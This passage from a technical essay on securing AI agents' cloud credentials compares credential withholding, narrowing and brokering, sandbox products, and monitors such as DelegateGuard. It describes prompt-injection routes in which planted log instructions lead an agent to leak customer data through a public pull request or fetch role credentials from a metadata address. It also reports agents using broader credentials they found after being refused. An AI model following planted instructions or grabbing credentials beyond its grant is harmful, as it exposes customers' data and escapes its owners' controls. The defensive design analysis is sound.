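Narrowing credentials for each task works only if the agent cannot also obtain the role's full credentials. If its code can fetch them from a metadata address, it can ignore the narrower set. Trusted software therefore has to assume the role, apply the session policy and pass only the narrowed credentials into a sandbox that has no other source of them.

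Somebody also has to write the session policy. Microsoft similarly recommends granting agents built on Foundry, its agent platform, only the permissions that the current task requires and recording the reason for every decision to allow or deny. Limiting permissions this way is easy for the bucket and the pull request, because the engineer can name both in advance.

A short lifetime does little about misuse during the task itself, because code can copy a bucket in minutes.

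### Credentials that work from one network

Anyone who copies an agent's credentials can normally use them from any computer, as Sonrai Security did with those from AgentCore's interpreter. An owner can prevent this by adding a condition to the role's policy that refuses requests from outside a named private network, which is one form of data perimeter.

This works only if the agent runs in a network that the owner controls. The owner also has to make exceptions for AWS services that act on the role's behalf, because their requests may come from Amazon's network.

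The condition does not restrict code that runs in the sandbox. The agent's commands come from the approved network, so the storage service accepts them whether the engineer or a planted instruction led to them. Reed (2026), in *Instance Metadata and Egress Hardening Cheat Sheet*, warns that on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, a private network route to the storage service reaches storage in any customer's account. Code in the sandbox could therefore read the summaries with the agent's role, then use an attacker's credentials to copy them to the attacker's bucket without crossing the public internet. To prevent this, the owner needs another rule that limits which accounts' storage the route can reach.

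Some owners use detection instead of a network condition, or alongside one. A detector compares the source of a request with the machine that received the credentials, and raises an alert if they do not match. It can cover resources that have no network condition, and it will not lock out a legitimate program that the owner forgot. The owner also learns from the alert that somebody has copied the credentials, whereas a refused request may go unnoticed unless someone reads the logs.

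But the alert may come too late, as it did when Mandiant repeated UNC2903's attack. A company that routes its traffic through another network may also get false alarms, because its legitimate requests appear to come from elsewhere.

Detection by location also misses an agent that uses its own machine's role from that machine, and an intruder who sends every request through the compromised machine, because in both cases the requests come from the expected place. To notice either one, an investigator needs evidence of unusual behaviour, such as a role listing buckets that it never listed before.

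### A broker outside the sandbox

With brokering, the agent's code sends GitHub a request to open the pull request but includes no token. The request passes through the broker, which checks the destination and the action against its rules. If the rules allow it, the broker adds the token and forwards the request. GitHub's response comes back to the sandbox without the token. The broker can also sign requests to read from the bucket and refuse other requests to it.

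The table compares the three responses for this task. It assumes that planted instructions have taken control of the agent's code.

| Response | How the agent gets the summaries | How the pull request gets opened | What hostile code can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Trusted software copies them in | Trusted software opens it | Put anything it has read into the proposed change |
| Narrowing | The agent reads them with a role for that bucket | The agent uses a token for that repository | Use both credentials, and copy them out while they last |
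| Brokering | The broker signs the agent's read requests | The broker adds the token to the agent's request | Send any request that the broker's rules allow |

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a test of one such broker, Corvic Security Vault. Researchers at Corvic AI, the company that makes the product, ran the test on 27 September 2026. In this product, each outside service has a record, called a connector, that holds its web address and credential. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

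The researchers ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, a source of economic data. They made 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. All 16 came out as expected:

- A request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user, although the code that sent it contained no credential.
- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
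- Three websites that repeat back whatever request they receive showed no credential.
- OpenAI's service, for which the sandbox had no connector, rejected requests for lack of a credential.
- The metadata addresses for Amazon's and Google's clouds were both unreachable.

The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no working network would have passed most of the other probes. The two metadata probes are weaker evidence than they look because both clouds use the same numeric address, so the requests probably tested a single route.

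The FRED connector failed because it put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address and returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't contradict the 16 expected results. Nothing leaked, but a company whose connector fails this way may be tempted to paste the key into the agent's instructions instead.

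The researchers describe the test as small and say it does not certify the product. They tested neither redirects, in which an approved site sends the request on to another address, nor a hostile site at an approved address. Both are obvious ways to try to make a broker send a credential to the wrong place. The results show only that the product kept two credentials out of its sandbox under ordinary probing.

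Brokering still leaves code in the sandbox with ambient authority. In the successful GitHub request, the code presented no credential, and GitHub accepted the request because of where the code ran. If the agent installs a malicious package in the same sandbox, the package can presumably send authenticated requests to GitHub too. However, the package cannot steal the token, and the broker can refuse requests that the task does not need.

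### Two designs from Microsoft and Amazon

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It investigates faults and, if the customer allows it, fixes them. Microsoft made it generally available in March 2026, according to *Hitzefrei for On-Call* (Reimling, 2026). Its job is similar to the log agent's, except that it can change production systems.

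Two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, explain their team's design in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). The team uses narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes. After a year in production, it concluded that these measures solved only part of the problem. Permanent credentials let the agent work alone but increase the risk, while requiring approval for every action leaves a person "operating the system one click at a time".

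The team therefore assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, whether because of a malicious line in a log or its own error, and moves control out of the model and into the surrounding software. Mehta and Agarwal argue that the agent could use a single tool call to bypass any control within its reach, such as a filter in its own shell. The same reasoning favours a broker over a rule inside the sandbox, because code in the sandbox cannot edit the broker. The engineers are describing their own product, and in the article they argue for its design but do not test it.

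AgentCore has a credential provider for services outside AWS. According to AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity*, the credentials it handles include API keys, certificates and OAuth access tokens. The service separates storing a credential from using it and logs every operation. AWS says this helps ensure that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens.

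That promise does not cover short-lived access tokens. An agent that receives one of these bearer tokens can leak it, so the design falls between brokering and narrowing. For the pull request, the design would keep the company's long-lived GitHub credential away from the agent, but it would not remove the execution role, whose credentials AgentCore's metadata service still gives to any code in the microVM.

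### The sandbox products of 2026

In 2026, cloud companies released several products for running agents, and most of the announcements emphasised isolation. In June, AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which give each agent or user session its own small virtual machine for up to eight hours, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026). As on AgentCore, isolating the code does not determine whether it receives a credential.

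Code that exploits a flaw in a node's kernel, the operating-system core that its containers share, can reach the other containers. Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes, released in November 2026, address this by giving a pod its own kernel in a small virtual machine that runs beside the EC2 instance rather than inside it (Vaughan-Nichols, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, 2026). The owner turns on the sandbox with one field in the pod's specification and pays nothing extra. Nitro Sandboxes have technical limitations, such as no direct access to graphics processors and a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor (InfoQ, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM*, 2026).

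A pod keeps its role inside the sandbox. AWS states that Pod Identity "works unchanged" in Nitro Sandboxes and that the address supplying the credentials is available inside. If the company moved the log agent's pod into one without changing its role, a planted instruction could still lead the agent to use that role. The separate kernel would protect other pods' credentials if hostile code tried to break out of its container.

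Nitro Sandboxes also have a confidential mode, which protects a workload from the host's administrators. In this mode, a key service can require attestation, cryptographic evidence of what software the sandbox is running, before it releases a secret. This helps against someone who replaces the agent with another program, but not against prompt injection, because the sandbox is still running the approved software when the agent follows a planted instruction.

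*Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) describes Google's Agent Substrate as open-source software that isolates agents on Kubernetes and frees computing capacity while they are idle. In November, Google announced that it was donating Agent Substrate and gVisor, its container isolation software, to the CNCF (InfoQ, *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF*, 2026). Neither isolation nor freeing idle capacity determines which credentials an agent receives, so an owner who adopts Agent Substrate still has to check the pod's service account, tokens and route to the node's metadata service.

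Other Kubernetes tools are designed for sandboxes that may have a legitimate need for credentials. The Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox includes an example, *Simulating AWS IRSA Locally with LocalStack*, that tests whether a sandboxed program correctly picks up AWS credentials through its service account. A sample sandbox definition from AWS sets the isolation type and the role separately, so an engineer can combine strong isolation with a powerful role.

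Google's Agent Compute Engine appears to go further than the other products. Venkatapathy and Jnagal's *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (2026) introduced it on 22 October as a computing service for very large numbers of agents. It splits an agent into a "brain", the software that calls the model, and "hands", a microVM that runs the commands. The brain stays outside the sandbox. Google promised customers a preview within months but gave no date, according to Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026).

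A later summary, Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026), reports that the service also keeps login credentials, API keys and refresh tokens outside the sandbox. A component called Agent Gateway authenticates each request and adds the secret it needs, which is brokering as defined above. The detail needs confirmation because the article condenses an InfoQ report, and Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles are written and published by AI agents without a human reading them first.

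Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes the gateway as the network entry and exit point for all of an agent's interactions. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* adds that the gateway applies access policies and logs the interactions. A component in that position could broker credentials, and its log would show what the agent asked for, which a log of the role's activity often does not.

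### The broker as a deputy

A broker holds authority that the agent lacks and uses it at the agent's request, so it can become a confused deputy. Gallo's proof applies to it directly. If the broker checks only whether it holds a credential for GitHub, anyone who can direct the agent can use that credential. A broker that let every sandbox name any of the company's connectors would have the same flaw as the Tymshare compiler.

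The company can avoid this by giving each session only the connectors its task needs, so that an agent cannot name a service it has no right to use. The broker can also check who asked for the work. Corvic's researchers recommend using fixed rules outside the model to check the request's destination, type and contents, and the user's rights. They also prefer giving each user a separate login over sharing an administrator's token. An engineer who is not allowed to write to a repository then cannot do so through the agent.

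These checks are easier to get right in a broker than in an agent. The broker is a fixed program that takes structured requests and does not interpret the text of web logs. An engineer can list everything the broker can do, which is not possible for an agent with a shell.

A broker is also an attractive target because it holds many credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* mentions that in June 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace those credentials. Every customer had to consider that their secrets might have been taken, although the disclosure did not establish that the intruders took them all.

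EKS Pod Identity delivers credentials to the pod, and Trend Micro found that a container with excessive privileges could intercept those handed out on a node and reuse them elsewhere, according to CRN's *AWS’ EKS Kubernetes ‘Critical Security’ Flaw Exposes Credentials, Says Trend Micro*. AWS replied that whoever operates the node or cluster is responsible for limiting such containers. A broker does not send the credential to the sandbox, so there would be no credential to intercept there, although the EKS weakness is sometimes used as an argument against intermediaries. The broker's own machine still needs protection.

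### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

Narrow permissions suit an agent working on a pull request, but an agent diagnosing a fault may not know which permissions it needs until it investigates. A role that is too narrow will block it, and an administrator tired of interruptions may then grant a broad one.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, measured how errors in both directions affect an agent. DelegateGuard is a monitor outside the model that checks every attempt to move data against a grant, which lists the agent's purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may use. An agent can pass part of its grant to a helper but can never add to it, and cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

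The researchers kept the monitor the same and changed only the grant, using 45 attacks and 45 matching legitimate tasks. A well-fitted grant stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate task. A grant with one extra outside destination, added for convenience, let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. A grant without permission to send data blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than a mistaken grant. It is therefore safer to give an agent few permissions at first and add more when it is refused, provided that a person or a fixed rule approves each addition. The company could let the log agent read fairly freely within the log system but require approval for any deletion or any new destination.

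An agent that is refused access may use a broader credential that it finds nearby, as some did in the database study. The company should remove such credentials from the sandbox and give the agent an approved way to ask for more access.

### Misusing a permitted action

An agent that holds no credentials can still do harm with the requests it is allowed to send. Corvic's researchers rated eight threats before and after adding their vault, scoring each as likelihood times impact, both on a scale of one to five. The score for finding a credential in the sandbox fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements. The second fell less because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a broker sends the request.

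Careful permissions do not remove the problem completely. The log agent has permission to read the bucket and open a pull request, and it needs both. If the repository is public, a planted instruction can make the agent copy customers' data from the summaries into the text of the pull request. Each step is permitted, and the broker adds the token as usual.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a monitor ignores the content and length of messages, it cannot block a message that contains a secret while allowing a harmless one that is otherwise identical. Let *a* describe everything about an action except its content: who acts, for what purpose, with what kind of data, by which operation, to which destination and under which grant. Let *m* be the content. The monitor's decision is then *f*(*a*, *m*) = *g*(*a*) for some rule *g*. If the monitor allows a harmless message *m*₁, then *g*(*a*)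 = allow, so it also allows a message *m*₂ that contains a secret. If outsiders can read messages at the destination, they can read the secret.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, but the assumption fits many real controls. A role's policy usually checks the action and the resource but not the content of the data. The result also does not depend on the model, so a better-behaved agent would attempt fewer leaks, but the monitor would be no better at stopping them.

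In experiments on 45 attacked workflows run with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, data leaked in 38 without the monitor and in 9 with it. All 9 were code reviews, the only type of task in which the permitted destination was public. The monitor did not block any legitimate task. We can infer little about current agents from the 38 leaks because the model is old and easily misled, but the 9 remaining leaks are the ones we would expect from the proof.

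The researchers also closed this gap with a monitor that checked message content and blocked any message containing a marked secret. It stopped all 26 attacks in one test, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending marked data to people entitled to it. Filtering would be harder in practice, since real secrets are not marked and an agent can reword or encode them.

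AWS's open-source Strands Box checks an agent's earlier actions before allowing a new command or request, according to Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*. A rule based on those actions could forbid public posts once an agent has read private data. That rule would suit many tasks but not this one, because the log agent has to read the bucket before it can write the pull request.

A simpler remedy is for the company to have the agent open its pull request in a private repository that only engineers with access to the summaries can read. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every permitted destination as private, the remaining leaks disappeared. If the code has to be public, an engineer can read the pull request before anyone publishes it, since publishing can't be undone. This adds a small burden of one approval per task.

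All of this assumes that the agent cannot bypass the monitor. DelegateGuard states that it needs a network rule to stop agents from opening direct connections to outside computers. A broker needs the same rule, which must also cover the metadata address. Otherwise the agent's code can fetch the machine's role credentials and send its own signed requests without going through the broker.
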